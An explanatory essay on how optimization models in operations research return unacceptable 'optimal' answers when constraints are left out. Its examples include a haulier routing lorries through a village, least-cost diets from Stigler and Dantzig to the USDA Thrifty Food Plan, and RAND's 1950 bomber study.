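# Missing constraints in operations research: optimal answers that people could not accept

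## How an optimization model is built and how a constraint goes missing

Operations research is the use of mathematical models to choose among possible courses of action, usually in organizations that allocate money, people, vehicles or machines. The field took shape in military planning during the Second World War and later spread to factories, airlines and public agencies. Its practitioners express a decision as a quantity to minimize or maximize and a list of limits, called constraints. A computer program then searches for the best plan within those limits. A missing constraint is a limit that the affected people would insist on but the modeller left out. Without it, the program can return a plan that is optimal in the model but unacceptable in practice.

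The field's best-known model, the linear program, dates from 1947. George Dantzig, a mathematician who advised the US Air Force comptroller, had to find a faster way to calculate deployment, training and supply schedules. In *Linear Programming*, a reminiscence from 1991, Dantzig recalls that military planners then worked without an explicit objective. They followed ad hoc ground rules issued by those in authority, because nobody could compare all the possible plans. Even 70 men can be assigned to 70 jobs in more than 10^100 ways. Dantzig replaced the ground rules with an explicit objective and proposed the simplex method, an algorithm that finds the best plan without checking every one.

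### The parts of a linear program

Decision variables are the numbers that the planner is free to choose, such as how many lorries take each road. The objective function is the single quantity, such as cost, that the model minimizes or maximizes. A constraint is a limit that every solution of the model must respect, and the feasible set contains all the solutions that satisfy the constraints in the model. In a linear program the objective and the constraints are all linear in the decision variables, so that doubling an activity doubles its cost and its use of every resource. For a minimization the usual form is

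minimize c·x subject to Ax ≥ b, x ≥ 0.

Here x is the list of decision variables, c is the list of unit costs, and c·x is the total cost. Each row of the table A and the matching entry of b form one constraint. An upper limit can be written in the same form by changing the signs, because v ≤ 20 is the same as −v ≥ −20. The solver is the software that finds the best solution in the feasible set.

*Linear Programming*, a set of lecture notes from Northwestern University, includes a small example with two variables. The goal is to minimize the cost, 3x₁ + 2x₂, subject to 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3 and x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 4, with neither variable negative. Each constraint allows the points on one side of a straight line, so the feasible set is a region with straight edges. Its four corners are (4, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 4), with costs of 12, 8, 7 and 8. The optimum is (1, 2), at a cost of 7.

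If an optimum exists, some corner of the region attains it, so checking the corners is enough. From a point inside the region, a small step in the direction of falling cost stays inside the region and lowers the cost, so no interior point can be optimal. Along a straight edge, the cost changes at a constant rate, so either one end is cheaper than the middle or the whole edge costs the same. The lecture notes *MATH484 Linear Programming* illustrate this for profit by sliding a line of equal profit across the region in the direction of rising profit. The optimum is the last point the line touches.

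Corner solutions also limit how mixed a plan can be. H. P. Williams notes in the textbook *Model Building in Mathematical Programming* that one would never expect more than m variables to be nonzero in a model with m linear constraints. McCarl and Spreen (1997) explain in *Validation of Programming Models* that a farming model with one constraint per region will show at most one activity in each region, which rarely matches what real farmers do. One remedy they list for this overspecialization is to add "flexibility constraints" that limit how much each activity may change.

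A binding constraint is one that the optimum meets exactly, so that relaxing it could change the answer. At (1, 2) in the Northwestern case, the first two constraints bind and the third has room to spare. The shadow price of a constraint is the change in the optimal objective when the constraint moves by one unit. Williams calculates shadow prices for a factory that can make five products with 288 hours of grinding, 192 of drilling and 384 of labour. The best plan makes 12 units of the first product, 7.2 of the second and none of the rest, for a weekly profit of £10,920. It uses all the grinding and labour hours. Another hour of grinding would add £6.25 to the profit, and another hour of labour would add £23.75. Another hour of drilling would add nothing, because some drilling time is already unused. These prices hold only within a range. Beyond 384 hours of grinding, each additional hour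 adds less. The solver computes shadow prices only for constraints in the model, so its output contains no price for a limit that the modeller left out.

### A haulier with two roads

Suppose that a haulier must send 100 lorries a day from a quarry to a railway yard. A trip by the village road costs 9 and a trip by the bypass costs 10. With v for the number of village trips and b for the number of bypass trips, the model is

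minimize 9v + 10b subject to v + b ≥ 100, v ≥ 0, b ≥ 0.

The corners are (100, 0), which costs 900, and (0, 100), which costs 1,000, so the optimum sends all 100 lorries through the village. The plan uses only one road because there is only one constraint. The size of the price difference does not affect this. If the bypass cost 9.01 per lorry, every lorry would still go through the village.

Now suppose that the villagers would accept at most 20 lorries a day. With the constraint v ≤ 20 in the model, the corners are (20, 80) and (0, 100), which cost 980 and 1,000. The optimum sends 20 lorries through the village and 80 round it, and costs 80 (8.9%) more than the optimum without the cap. The cap binds, and its shadow price is 1 per trip, because each further village trip would cost 9 and replace a bypass trip that costs 10. If the cap were above 100, its shadow price would be zero.

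Leaving out one constraint can also make the shadow prices of the others wrong. A 101st lorry would cost the haulier 9 without the cap but 10 with it, because the cap forces that lorry onto the bypass. A firm that used the model without the cap to quote for an extra contract would therefore quote too low.

### Too many constraints and too few

A linear program can be infeasible, unbounded or solvable, according to *Interpreting and using the solution of a linear programming model*, a chapter of Williams's textbook. It is infeasible when its constraints contradict one another, which leaves the feasible set empty. If the haulier capped the village road at 20 trips and the bypass at 70, no plan could move 100 lorries, and the solver would report this at once. In *Diet and Other Input Models*, Fourer, Gay and Kernighan (2003) encountered both missing and contradictory constraints in a small model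 of a week's meals. For the first version, the solver reported "optimal solution found" and gave a diet of 46⅔ packages of macaroni and cheese. After they added limits on variety, sodium and calories, it reported "infeasible problem".

Leaving out a constraint can only enlarge the feasible set or leave it unchanged, because every plan that satisfies the full list of constraints also satisfies the shorter one. The minimum therefore cannot rise. In the Northwestern case, deleting the third constraint leaves the optimum at 7, while deleting the second lowers it to 6⅔. When the minimum falls, the error looks like an improvement. If the haulier's drivers had kept to 20 village trips by custom, the firm would be paying 980 a day, and a model without that cap would show a saving of 8%, with nothing in the output to indicate that the saving was not real.

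The one exception is when the missing constraint was all that kept profit from rising without limit, because the solver then reports that the model is unbounded. McCarl (1998), in *A Note on Fixing Misbehaving Mathematical Programs*, makes a model of two farms unbounded by dropping the limits on rented land and entering a cattle price in the wrong units. *Dealing with Models that are Unbounded* (2020), a guide for users of the GAMS modelling software, lists omitted constraints among the possible causes and warns that the variable the solver marks may not be the one causing the problem. This warning from the solver offers little protection in cost minimization. If no unit cost and no variable can be negative, total cost cannot fall below zero, so the solver will find an optimum whenever a feasible solution exists. If the haulier deleted even the requirement to move 100 lorries, the solver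 would report an optimal plan of no trips at a cost of zero.

McCarl calls infeasible and unbounded models the easy cases for this reason, and considers an optimal but unrealistic answer worse. People can recognize such an answer only if they already have an idea of what sensible values look like.

The asymmetry is only partial, because a needless constraint also produces no message if it doesn't conflict with the others. If the model sets a cap of 10 where the village would accept 20, the plan costs the haulier 990 instead of 980. Williams has a mechanical test for models that are too strict. The modeller takes a plan from experience that does better than the model's optimum and checks which constraints it violates. For models that are too loose, the modeller presents the solution in plain terms as a proposed operating policy and asks the managers to spell out why it is impossible. He thinks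 optimizing helps here, because an optimum pushes some resources to their limit and is fairly likely to violate any physical restriction that the modeller ignored.

That works for a physical limit that the managers know about. But the haulier's plan is physically possible, so a manager looking for a reason why 100 lorries cannot use the village road will find none.

### Three ways to leave a constraint out

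Sometimes a constraint is missing because nobody building the model thought of it. The village bridge may be closed to lorries on market days, which the drivers know but the modeller at head office does not. McCarl lists omitted constraints among the ordinary mistakes of modelling, along with typing errors and wrong units. Replacing ground rules with an explicit objective, as Dantzig did in 1947, can lead to such omissions. Dantzig held that ground rules are at best a means of carrying out the objective, which is surely true of many rules. But a rule such as "keep out of the village where you can" may be the only record of a limit, and a modeller who replaces the rules with a cost function can lose that limit without noticing.

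In other cases the limit is known but hard to quantify. Everyone at the firm may agree that lorries passing a school are noisy and dangerous without knowing whether the cap should be 20 or 40. The harm may also grow faster than the traffic, which a single linear term cannot express. Harold Hotelling, a statistician and economist, raised the general point when Dantzig presented linear programming to the Econometric Society, objecting that the world is nonlinear. The mathematician John von Neumann replied for Dantzig that the method should be used only where its axioms hold. Dantzig later granted that Hotelling was right, but added that linear inequalities can approximate most of the nonlinear relations that planners meet. If so, agreeing on a number for the village's limit is harder than expressing the limit in the model.

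The third possibility is that the limit mattered to people who were not the client. The haulier pays for the model, and the usual checks on it do not consult the villagers who hear the lorries. For models that recommend a decision, McCarl and Spreen take the decision maker's reliance on the model as the ultimate test of validity, and Williams's test is a conversation with management. A plan can pass both tests even if the whole village objects to it. *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* (Dantzig, 1983) attributes the ad hoc character of real planning to the many special-interest groups involved, and some of the old ground rules may have been settlements among such groups. The shadow price is no substitute for hearing from the villagers, because it measures what the cap costs the haulier, 1 per trip, and not what a quiet street is worth to the people who live on it.

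These causes overlap, because a firm has little reason to measure noise that does not affect it. They still need different remedies. A traffic survey might show whether the cap should be 20 or 40, but it will not help villagers whom nobody intends to consult.

### A missing constraint or a wrong objective

One could object that the haulier's list of constraints was complete and that the fault lay in the objective, which left out the cost of the harm to the village. A penalty term shows how far this is right. Let u be the number of village trips above 20, and charge p for each of them:

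minimize 9v + 10b + pu subject to v + b ≥ 100, v − u ≤ 20, and v, b, u ≥ 0.

Every village trip after the twentieth now costs 9 + p, against 10 by the bypass. If p is greater than 1, the optimum is 20 village trips and 80 bypass trips, as under the cap, but if p is less than 1, all 100 lorries go through the village. This threshold of 1 is the cap's shadow price. The original model, with no cap, is the case p = 0, so we can describe its fault as either a missing constraint or a missing cost. In linear programs generally, a penalty larger than a constraint's shadow price gives the same optimum as the constraint itself. Williams recommends replacing a constraint with a penalty when the constraint may be too severe, because the model then stays feasible and u measures the size of any violation. He adds that the penalty is the more accurate description in some applications, such as when a firm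 can buy extra capacity.

However, the equivalence depends on the threshold of 20. A modeller correcting the objective would more naturally put a flat charge on every village trip, but no flat charge singles out the plan that the villagers would accept. A charge below 1 leaves all 100 lorries in the village, a charge above 1 sends them all to the bypass, and at exactly 1 every split costs the same. The modeller has to find out the village's threshold whether they add a constraint or correct the objective.

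A penalty also has to be updated when other costs change. If the modeller sets p at 1.5 and the cost of a bypass trip then rises to 11, the cap's shadow price becomes 2 and the penalty is too small. Sending every lorry through the village costs 900 in haulage and 120 in penalties, or 1,020 in all, while the 20–80 split costs 1,060, so the solver again chooses the plan that the villagers reject. Under the hard cap, the split stays at 20 and 80 whatever the bypass costs, even at 1,000 a trip, when the villagers themselves might not insist on the cap.

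## The least-cost diet from Stigler to present-day food planning

The diet problem is to find the cheapest set of foods that meets a list of nutritional requirements. Textbooks use it to introduce linear programming, and it is also one of the best-documented cases of missing constraints. Since 1945, economists and operations researchers have solved it many times under different constraints. They usually published both the foods and the cost, so readers can see what the added constraints changed.

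### Stigler's subsistence diet

In *The Cost of Subsistence*, the economist George Stigler (1945) noted that experts had recommended many "low-cost" diets, but that nobody, so far as he knew, had found the minimum cost of the nutrients in them. He tried to find it for a moderately active man weighing 154 pounds, who could choose among 77 foods at August 1939 prices. *The Diet Problem Revisited* (Bassi, 1976) lists the nine requirements, which Stigler took from the US National Research Council's 1943 allowances. The man needed at least 3,000 calories and 70 grams of protein a day, and minimum amounts of calcium, iron and five vitamins. None of these requirements set an upper limit or concerned taste.

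The simplex method did not exist yet, so Stigler worked by elimination. He removed every food that provided less of all nine nutrients per dollar than some other food. He then experimented with the remaining foods, because he knew of no "direct method of finding the minimum of a linear function". *The "Stigler Gap"* (Locks, 1980) reproduces the result. Over a year, the man would eat 370 pounds of wheat flour, 285 pounds of dried navy beans, 111 pounds of cabbage, 23 pounds of spinach and 57 cans of evaporated milk. That is roughly a pound of flour and three-quarters of a pound of dried beans a day. The year's food cost $39.93, or about 11 cents a day. When Stigler repeated the calculation at August 1944 prices, pancake flour and pork liver replaced the beans and the milk, and the cost rose to $59.88.

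Stigler meant his diet as a yardstick for the official diets, not as a menu. "No one recommends these diets", he wrote, in a passage that Garille and Gass (2001) quote in *Stigler's Diet Problem Revisited*. Dantzig (1990), in *The Diet Problem*, recalls that a government home economist turned cold when he asked her for data on the subject. She was furious about a footnote in which Stigler mocked officials for recommending "low-cost" diets at twice the necessary price. The factor of two was about right. The cheapest comparable diet by Hazel Stiebeling, whose plans the US Department of Agriculture published, cost between 17.8 and 22.8 cents a day in 1938. Stiebeling's plans, however, included some food from each of twelve groups, among them eggs, fruit and lean meat, and Stigler's model had no such constraint. He did not need one to estimate the lowest possible cost, but a diet that people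 were meant to eat would need a constraint on taste.

In 1947, Dantzig needed a large problem on which to test the simplex method. Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards ran the test on Stigler's data with nine clerks and hand-operated desk calculators, which took about 120 man-days. The optimal diet cost $39.69 a year, 24 cents (0.6%) less than Stigler's. *Stigler's diet problem* (Gass and Harris, 2001) lists the foods in the optimal diet as wheat flour, cabbage, spinach, dried navy beans and beef liver. The exact method replaced Stigler's evaporated milk with liver, but it could not make the diet more palatable because the constraints were the same.

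### Dantzig's own diet

In the early 1950s, Dantzig moved to the RAND Corporation, a research organization in California, and his doctor told him to lose weight. He decided to use a linear program to choose his meals. His colleague Ray Fulkerson objected that they solved models for other people to follow, not for themselves.

Dantzig limited the diet to fewer than 1,500 calories a day. He wasn't trying to save money, so instead of minimizing cost he maximized the total weight of the food, excluding its water, which he hoped would keep him from feeling hungry. He put data on more than 500 foods into RAND's IBM 701 computer and told his wife, Anne, that he would eat whatever came out.

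Dantzig's first computed diet was plausible except for 500 gallons of vinegar. His data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with a water content of zero, so all of its weight counted towards fullness. He decided that vinegar was not a food and ran the program again. The next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He mixed four in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it. Dantzig then limited bouillon to three cubes a day, and he calls this the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming.

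The third answer contained two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted that he would reach the hospital alive and limited him to a couple of cupfuls, so he added an upper bound on bran. The program then returned almost the same menu, with two pounds of blackstrap molasses in place of the bran. Anne then put him on her own diet, using the better ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

Only the vinegar result came from bad data. Vinegar is mostly water, so with a correct figure for its water content it would have counted for very little. Instead of correcting the figure, Dantzig dropped vinegar from the list, which had the same effect as an upper limit of zero. The data on bouillon cubes, bran and molasses may have been accurate, and those results came from missing upper limits. The doctor's reply suggests that the requirements had no limit on salt because the experts who wrote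 them expected human readers, who would know not to drink a cup of brine.

The objective made matters worse because dry weight is a crude measure of fullness, and in a linear objective the 200th bouillon cube counts for as much as the first.

Dantzig's method of adding one bound after each absurd answer also has a weakness, which the molasses exposed. A bound on a single food does not restrict the foods most like it, so the solver will switch to the best of these. A limit on bouillon cubes leaves other salty foods unrestricted, whereas a limit on salt would have covered them all. With 500 foods on the list, Dantzig could not have known how many more rounds he needed.

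### More nutrients and upper limits

Bassi's results suggest that a longer list of nutrients does not produce a more normal diet, at least when every requirement is a minimum. He priced 117 foods in Illinois supermarkets in July 1975. With Stigler's nine nutrients at the allowances current at the time, the cheapest diet contained six foods and cost $139.14 a year. Adding seven more nutrients, including zinc, magnesium and vitamin E, raised the cost by $20.44, or 15%, but the diet still contained only seven foods, and two-thirds of its weight was flour.

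Upper limits do more to make least-cost diets acceptable. Wallingford and Masters (2025), in *Least-cost diets to teach optimization and consumer behavior*, explain that early diet models often had only lower bounds on a few nutrients, so their solutions contained a few foods in extreme quantities. Their own model, a classroom exercise with prices from Boston shops, has 21 lower bounds and 16 upper bounds. They report that its solution consists of familiar foods that students can imagine eating, although it would still fall short of the official US dietary guidelines.

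Wallingford and Masters also give a small example in which leaving out one constraint would starve the eater. A woman of 30 needs at least 18 milligrams of iron and 700 micrograms of vitamin A a day, and she can choose between black beans and butternut squash. The cheapest combination is 6.30 servings of beans and 0.94 of squash, at $2.75 a day, but it provides only 878 of the 2,330 calories she needs. Enough beans and squash to supply the rest would exceed the upper limit on iron, so the two-food model is infeasible with an energy constraint. Adding corn flour makes it feasible. The cheapest diet then has 4.82 servings of corn flour, 1.14 of beans and 0.94 of squash. It costs $2.48, less than the deficient diet, because corn flour is a cheaper source of iron than beans.

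A diet model can also lose its minimum energy requirement when the objective changes. *The Diet Problem Revisited* (Paul Smith, 1961), a half-joking note for overweight economists, minimized calories instead of cost. It dropped the old minimum of 3,000 calories without setting a new one, and kept eight requirements for protein, minerals and vitamins. The optimal daily diet was 14 ounces of haddock, 40 lettuce leaves, 1.4 cups of cooked turnip tops and almost half a cup of wheat germ, a total of 349 calories. Smith suggested adding other foods to bring the total up to 900, the level of the commercial slimming diets of the time. He had removed some foods as unpalatable before he ran the model, and he admitted that this involved his own value judgments.

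### What palatability costs

Limits on servings are the simplest constraints on taste, and their cost is easy to calculate. The NEOS Guide, an online reference on optimization, has an example with three foods and requirements for calories and vitamin A. If nobody may eat more than ten servings of any food, the cheapest diet is 10 servings of milk, 10 of bread and 1.94 of corn, at $3.15 a day. Raising the limits on milk and bread to 11 lowers the cost to $2.99, and removing all serving limits would lower it to about $2.91. At the ten-serving limit, the shadow price of the limit on bread is 11 cents a serving, more than twice the price of bread, because corn, a much more expensive source of calories, has to replace it.

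Victor Smith, an economist at Michigan State University, made the first thorough attempt to build taste into the full problem. His work from the 1950s and early 1960s, which Locks summarizes, started with a model of nutrition alone for a family of three. At 1955 prices, the family's diet contained six foods and cost 33.6 cents per person per day. Smith then added constraints in stages, drawn from surveys of what families bought. Some of these constraints made the model include foods that people eat together, such as bread and butter, together. His largest model set minimum quantities for 41 foods that at least 90% of the surveyed families had consumed. The resulting diet had 62 foods and cost 52.3 cents. Smith called the difference between the cost of subsistence and the cost of a diet people would accept the "Stigler gap".

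Locks measured the gap at January 1976 prices in Stillwater, Oklahoma, using 392 foods and upper and lower limits on almost every nutrient. His plain model allowed up to 90 servings of each food a month, or one at every meal, and gave a diet of 20 foods for $15.55 a month. The man would eat brown and white sugar with every meal, and chocolate snaps, vanilla wafers and hominy grits with nearly every meal.

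For the palatable diet, Locks used the "separation rating", the minimum number of meals that dietitians set between two servings of the same food. A food with a rating of s can appear at most 90/(s + 1) times a month, so a food rated 8 can appear at most ten times. He added 12 other constraints, including at least 60 servings of meat or fish, at most four candy bars, and a serving of tartar sauce with every serving of fish. The new diet had 68 foods and cost $34.51 a month. The two nutritionists who advised the project thought it was relatively good.

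| Model | Constraints added | Cost per person per day | Number of foods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bassi, 1975 prices | Seven more nutrients | 38.1 to 43.7 cents (+15%) | 6 to 7 |
| Victor Smith, 1955 prices | Minimum quantities of 41 common foods, and other limits on taste | 33.6 to 52.3 cents (+56%) | 6 to 62 |
| Locks, 1976 prices | Separation ratings and 12 palatability constraints | 51.8 cents to $1.15 (+122%) | 20 to 68 |

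The percentages are not directly comparable because the three models began with different foods and different limits. Locks called his limits and ratings somewhat arbitrary, and he reported only their joint effect on the cost. Still, in both models with taste constraints, those constraints added far more to the cost than Bassi's seven nutrients did.

The palatable diet also shows how a solver handles such constraints. Of its 68 foods, 56 were at their upper limits, because the solver used each cheap food as often as the ratings allowed before moving to the next. The diet had exactly the minimum 60 servings of meat and poultry. It contained no fish, so it automatically satisfied the rule about tartar sauce. It met the fruit requirement mostly with canned juice, which was cheaper.

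Joseph Balintfy, who developed a menu-planning system for hospitals and other institutions, avoided many of these difficulties by choosing among dishes instead of ingredients. A casserole that a hospital already serves has passed some test of taste, so nobody needs to write a constraint about which of its ingredients go together. Balintfy's *A Mathematical Programming System for Food Management Applications* (1975) describes the remaining constraints, which covered nutrition, the structure of meals, the compatibility of dishes and variety from day to day. Dietitians could adjust the solution at the computer. Locks reports that the system reduced raw food costs by 9–34% while meeting all nutritional needs. Food that satisfies constraints on taste looks expensive next to Stigler's diet, but hospitals could evidently provide it for less than they had been spending.

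Balintfy later moved taste from the constraints to the objective. The model in *The Cost of Decent Subsistence* (1979) maximizes a measure of how much people like their food, subject to a budget and the dietary requirements. The measure depends on how often people eat each food and how much of it they eat, so it can account for boredom, unlike Dantzig's linear objective. On a small budget, people have to give up foods they like to get enough calories. This sacrifice shrinks as the budget grows, and Balintfy defined the cost of decent subsistence as the budget at which the marginal utility of calories reaches zero. The definition requires no list of forbidden menus, but it does require estimates of people's preferences from surveys or purchase data.

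Garille and Gass recalculated the least-cost diet from Stigler's 77 foods, using new nutrient data and April 1998 prices. According to *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000), a press release from the professional society INFORMS, the minimum cost was $651.27 a year for a man and $535.27 for a woman. The man's diet had 12 foods from all six of the government's food groups, an improvement on Stigler's five foods. But it included more than seven tablespoons of lard a day and about a hundredth of an ounce of beef liver. Both diets also exceeded the upper limit for manganese and supplied too little copper, so those limits cannot have been among the model's constraints. INFORMS concedes that people cannot follow such diets literally, but adds that the same method has been very valuable for mixing chicken and cattle feed.

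### Eating habits in the Thrifty Food Plan

Some people still use the diet problem as Stigler did, to find a minimum cost. Wallingford and Masters list several, including researchers who use least-cost diets to set poverty lines or to track the price of healthy food. The World Food Programme uses them in its Fill the Nutrient Gap work in low-income countries. The United States government, however, uses a diet model to decide how much help people receive to buy food, so the diet has to be one that people might eat.

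The model is the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) Thrifty Food Plan, which determines the maximum benefit in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the successor to food stamps. SNAP served an average of 42.1 million people a month in 2023, according to Tufts University's *Thrifty Food Plan Calculator*. The plan's cost each June sets benefits for the fiscal year that begins in October, according to USDA's *Thrifty Food Plan, 2021* (2021). USDA's 2021 revision of the plan raised benefits by an average of 21%.

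The plan reverses Stigler's formulation. As Wilde and Fryling (2025), in *User Guide*, explain, the algorithm looks for a diet as similar as possible to what healthy eaters already consume, and cost becomes one of the constraints. In outline, the model is

minimize d(x, h) subject to c·x ≤ B, L ≤ Ax ≤ U, x ≥ 0.

Here h is the list of quantities that people eat now, and d measures the distance between that diet and the proposed one. B is the cost limit, and L and U are the lower and upper limits on nutrients. The full model also has practicality constraints.

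Suppose a household needs ten servings of pulses a week and now eats five of beans at 10 cents each and five of lentils at 12 cents each, for a total of $1.10. A cost-minimizing model would switch the household entirely to beans, for $1.00. With a budget of $1.06, the habit-based model gives seven servings of beans and three of lentils, the smallest change that the budget permits. The modeller does not need to set a limit on beans, because the existing diet indicates how much variety the household likes.

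This protection weakens as the budget shrinks. At a budget of $1.00, the only feasible plan in the example is ten servings of beans, whatever the household's habits. In 2025, *Variations on the Thrifty Food Plan*, by Zhao, Fan and colleagues, examined the real plan with models and data that replicate the 2021 revision. The model diets differed greatly from current consumption. Although the objective was to keep the diets similar to current consumption, the limits on cost and nutrition excluded all but 29 of the 97 food categories.

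People still adjust the constraints by hand, much as Dantzig did. *Thrifty Food Plan*, a 2022 audit by the Government Accountability Office, gives an example. USDA publishes the code and data, so outsiders can change the constraints and rerun the model.

The plan also relies on an average diet, which can hide limits that matter a great deal to some households. A person with coeliac disease cannot eat wheat bread, however common it is nationally. Tufts University (2025) lists lactose-free and gluten-free diets among the variations its researchers want to test. The maximum SNAP benefit is based on the standard plan, even for households that need one of these diets.

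## RAND's 1950 study of the best bomber

Dantzig learned at breakfast that his diet model lacked a limit on salt. His future colleagues at RAND could not test their answer that way when they tried to calculate, in the late 1940s, which bombers and atomic bombs the United States should buy for a war with the Soviet Union. They finished their Strategic Bombing Systems Analysis (R-173) in March 1950. The US Air Force, which had paid for the work, rejected the recommendation.

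### A science of warfare

RAND began in 1946 as an Army Air Forces project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent non-profit in 1948. The historian David Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, describes RAND's early ambition to build a complete "science of warfare". During the Second World War, operations researchers had answered fairly small questions, such as what formation bombers should fly in. RAND's mathematicians hoped to treat the whole of war in a similar way, and called their method systems analysis.

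Barry Watts gives the fullest account of the bombing study in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, a history published by the defence research institute CSBA. Watts traces the study's objective to Warren Weaver, a mathematician who advised RAND and thought of military worth as a margin of profit, "the largest excess of return over cost". Edwin Paxson, who had done operations research for American bomber crews in England, took charge of the core analysis in 1947. His team tried to put every part of a single atomic attack into equations, including the chance that a crew would find its target and the effect of stress on its aim. The design of the aircraft alone required more than a hundred equations. Some results did not match experience. In the team's model of air combat, a well-placed fighter had a 60% chance of shooting down a bomber, but the wartime figure was 2%.

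By June 1949 the work had no end in sight, and RAND's director, Frank Collbohm, pressed for results. Paxson then restated the problem. Given "a fixed amount of fissile material and a fixed sum of money", the team would find the bombs and aircraft that did the most damage in an initial strike. In outline, the model was

maximize D(x, y) subject to C(x, y) ≤ B, F(y) ≤ M.

Here x is the number of aircraft of each type, y is the number of bombs of each type, and D is the damage from the first strike. C is the cost of buying the force and keeping it at strength for four years, B is the budget, F is the fissile material in the bombs, and M is the amount available. Even with the problem in this form, the team had more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs to compare.

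### From damage per dollar to cheap bombers

Paxson judged the bombers by damage for a fixed cost, damage per pound of aircraft lost and damage per aircrew lost. All three measures favoured turboprops, in which a turbine engine drives a propeller, over jets. The first two pointed to an aircraft weighing about 107,000 pounds and the third to one weighing about 170,000. Hounshell describes the proposed fleet as a huge number of inexpensive bombers of the Second World War type, although no bomber in that war had turboprop engines.

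An example with invented numbers shows how maximizing damage per dollar can lead to such a fleet. Suppose the Air Force has $100 million and 100 atomic bombs. A turboprop costs $1 million and has a 50% chance of reaching its target, while a jet costs $2 million and has a 90% chance. Each bomber carries one bomb, and every bomber that reaches its target gets home. The money buys 100 turboprops, which deliver 50 bombs on average, or 50 jets, which deliver 45. A jet is 1.8 times as likely to get through but costs twice as much, so the turboprops do more damage per dollar.

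This ranking depends on the war ending after one strike, because a bomber's safe return then has no value. If there is a second strike, the 45 surviving jets deliver another 40.5 bombs, for a total of 85.5. The surviving turboprops have no bombs left to carry. Even with unlimited bombs, they would deliver only 75 over both strikes.

A larger budget also reverses the ranking. With $200 million, the Air Force could buy 200 turboprops, but with only 100 bombs to carry, they would still deliver 50, assuming the empty aircraft do not help the others get through. The same money would buy 100 jets, which would deliver 90. The binding constraint is money at the lower budget but bombs at the higher one, so a study of only the lower budget would not show where the ranking changes.

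### Fissile material, aircrews and later strikes

Hounshell writes that the analysts totally ignored how little fissile material the United States had, but Paxson's problem statement includes a fixed amount of it. The criticism could still be right if the amount in the model was far above the real stock, which grew from 170 bombs to 299 during 1950. But by 1959 the country had more than 12,000 nuclear weapons, so a limit that was accurate in 1950 would have been far too strict for much of the bombers' service life.

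The study also took some account of aircrews, since one of its three ratios measured damage per crew lost. That ratio raised the recommended weight of the bomber by 59%. However, the problem statement set no limit on how many crews could be lost in a strike, and the ratio was a poor substitute for one. In the invented example, the jets deliver nine bombs for every crew lost, whether the Air Force sends 50 jets or one. The RAND economists Charles Hitch and Roland McKean later objected more generally that ratios can hide the absolute size of a gain or a cost.

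The study left out later strikes. In the terms of the haulier's model, this can be treated as a fault in the objective, which counted only the damage from the first mission, or as a missing constraint requiring enough bombers to survive for a second. Watts adds that the team did not consider a limited first strike, or an attack on Soviet nuclear forces instead of cities. The team also assumed that the United States would have no hydrogen bombs before 1960. President Truman announced in January 1950 that the country would pursue them, probably too late for Paxson to change the study, and the first test took place in November 1952.

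### The Air Force's objections

In June 1950, General George Kenney of the Air University, which educates Air Force officers, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff in dismay at the "budget" bombers. His staff mainly argued that jets would be more efficient if the Air Force had more money, and that the single-strike scenario ignored the value of bombers that could fly again.

Events soon supported the argument about money. Truman's budget for the 1950 fiscal year had limited defence spending to $14.3 billion. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Defense Department's budget authority rose to over $47 billion for 1951 and over $60 billion for 1952. Paxson could not have predicted the invasion, but he could have reported how the best bomber changed with the budget. The argument about later strikes was also sound, although Kenney's staff said only that the jet was likely to have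 an advantage.

There was also the practical objection that switching away from jets would be disruptive. The Air Force had agreed with Boeing on an all-jet design for the long-range B-52 in October 1948, and it ordered 87 B-47 jet bombers the next month. But these earlier decisions are not evidence that jets were better.

The officers' taste also played a part. Hounshell quotes the journalist Fred Kaplan's remark that Air Force officers, nearly all of them pilots, "hated the study", and explains that they wanted an aircraft that would push performance far beyond existing limits. A turboprop was not a foolish idea, since the B-52 began as a straight-wing turboprop concept, according to General Aviation News' *Designers scrambled into the jet age after World War II* (2019). Unlike the arguments about budgets and later strikes, a wish for the most advanced bomber would not persuade someone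 who had no interest in flying it. But taste and practical concerns are hard to separate completely, because pilots who want a faster bomber may also want a better chance of coming home.

Watts concludes that the Air Force was right to reject the recommendation, citing the B-52's decades of service. That record is good evidence that a bomber can be valuable long after its first mission, but weaker evidence about which bomber would have done more damage in an atomic war in the 1950s, because no such war took place.

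The Air Force rejected this result but still embraced systems analysis. Many officers saw that the method's apparent rigour would help them compete with the other services for money.

### The specification problem

RAND's researchers came to call their difficulty the "specification problem". They had to decide what they were optimizing and what they ought to optimize, and they were unsure whether they could optimize at all in something as uncertain as nuclear war. In 1948 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan had warned in a RAND memorandum that nobody could define military worth without considering the total objectives of military action.

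RAND's next large project, on air defence, began with a plan for 54 component analyses, which its designers later reduced to seven. In March 1951, before the full report was ready, RAND (1951) set out the study's main assumptions and invited the Air Force to scrutinize them. Hounshell nevertheless counts it as a second failure. RAND's management decided to stop doing broad systems analyses in the field and concentrate on smaller problems.

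Some of RAND's economists had doubts about such studies. Armen Alchian's essay "What Is the Best System?" is in his collected works (Alchian 2006). In *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis*, Alchian and Kessel (1954) warned that the studies would do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft unless the conditions of their use changed.

Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, thought that analysts usually "solved" the problem of choosing a criterion by adopting the first plausible one that came to mind. In his view, an exact solution under the wrong criterion answered the wrong question. McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, developed the point in a lecture with a joke about a motorcycle policeman chasing a speeding car. The policeman judged his progress by how fast he was closing the gap, so when the car suddenly accelerated away, he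 concluded that his motorcycle had stopped, and got off.

McKean explained that analysts can rarely measure what their clients ultimately want, so they use a "proximate" criterion that they hope will lead toward it. He said their optimization is always incomplete because they compare only some of the alternatives, can allow for only a few events outside their control, and use an imperfect criterion. All three reasons apply to R-173. Its 400,000 combinations were all variations on one kind of attack, the Korean War overturned its budget, and damage per dollar was a crude stand-in for national security.

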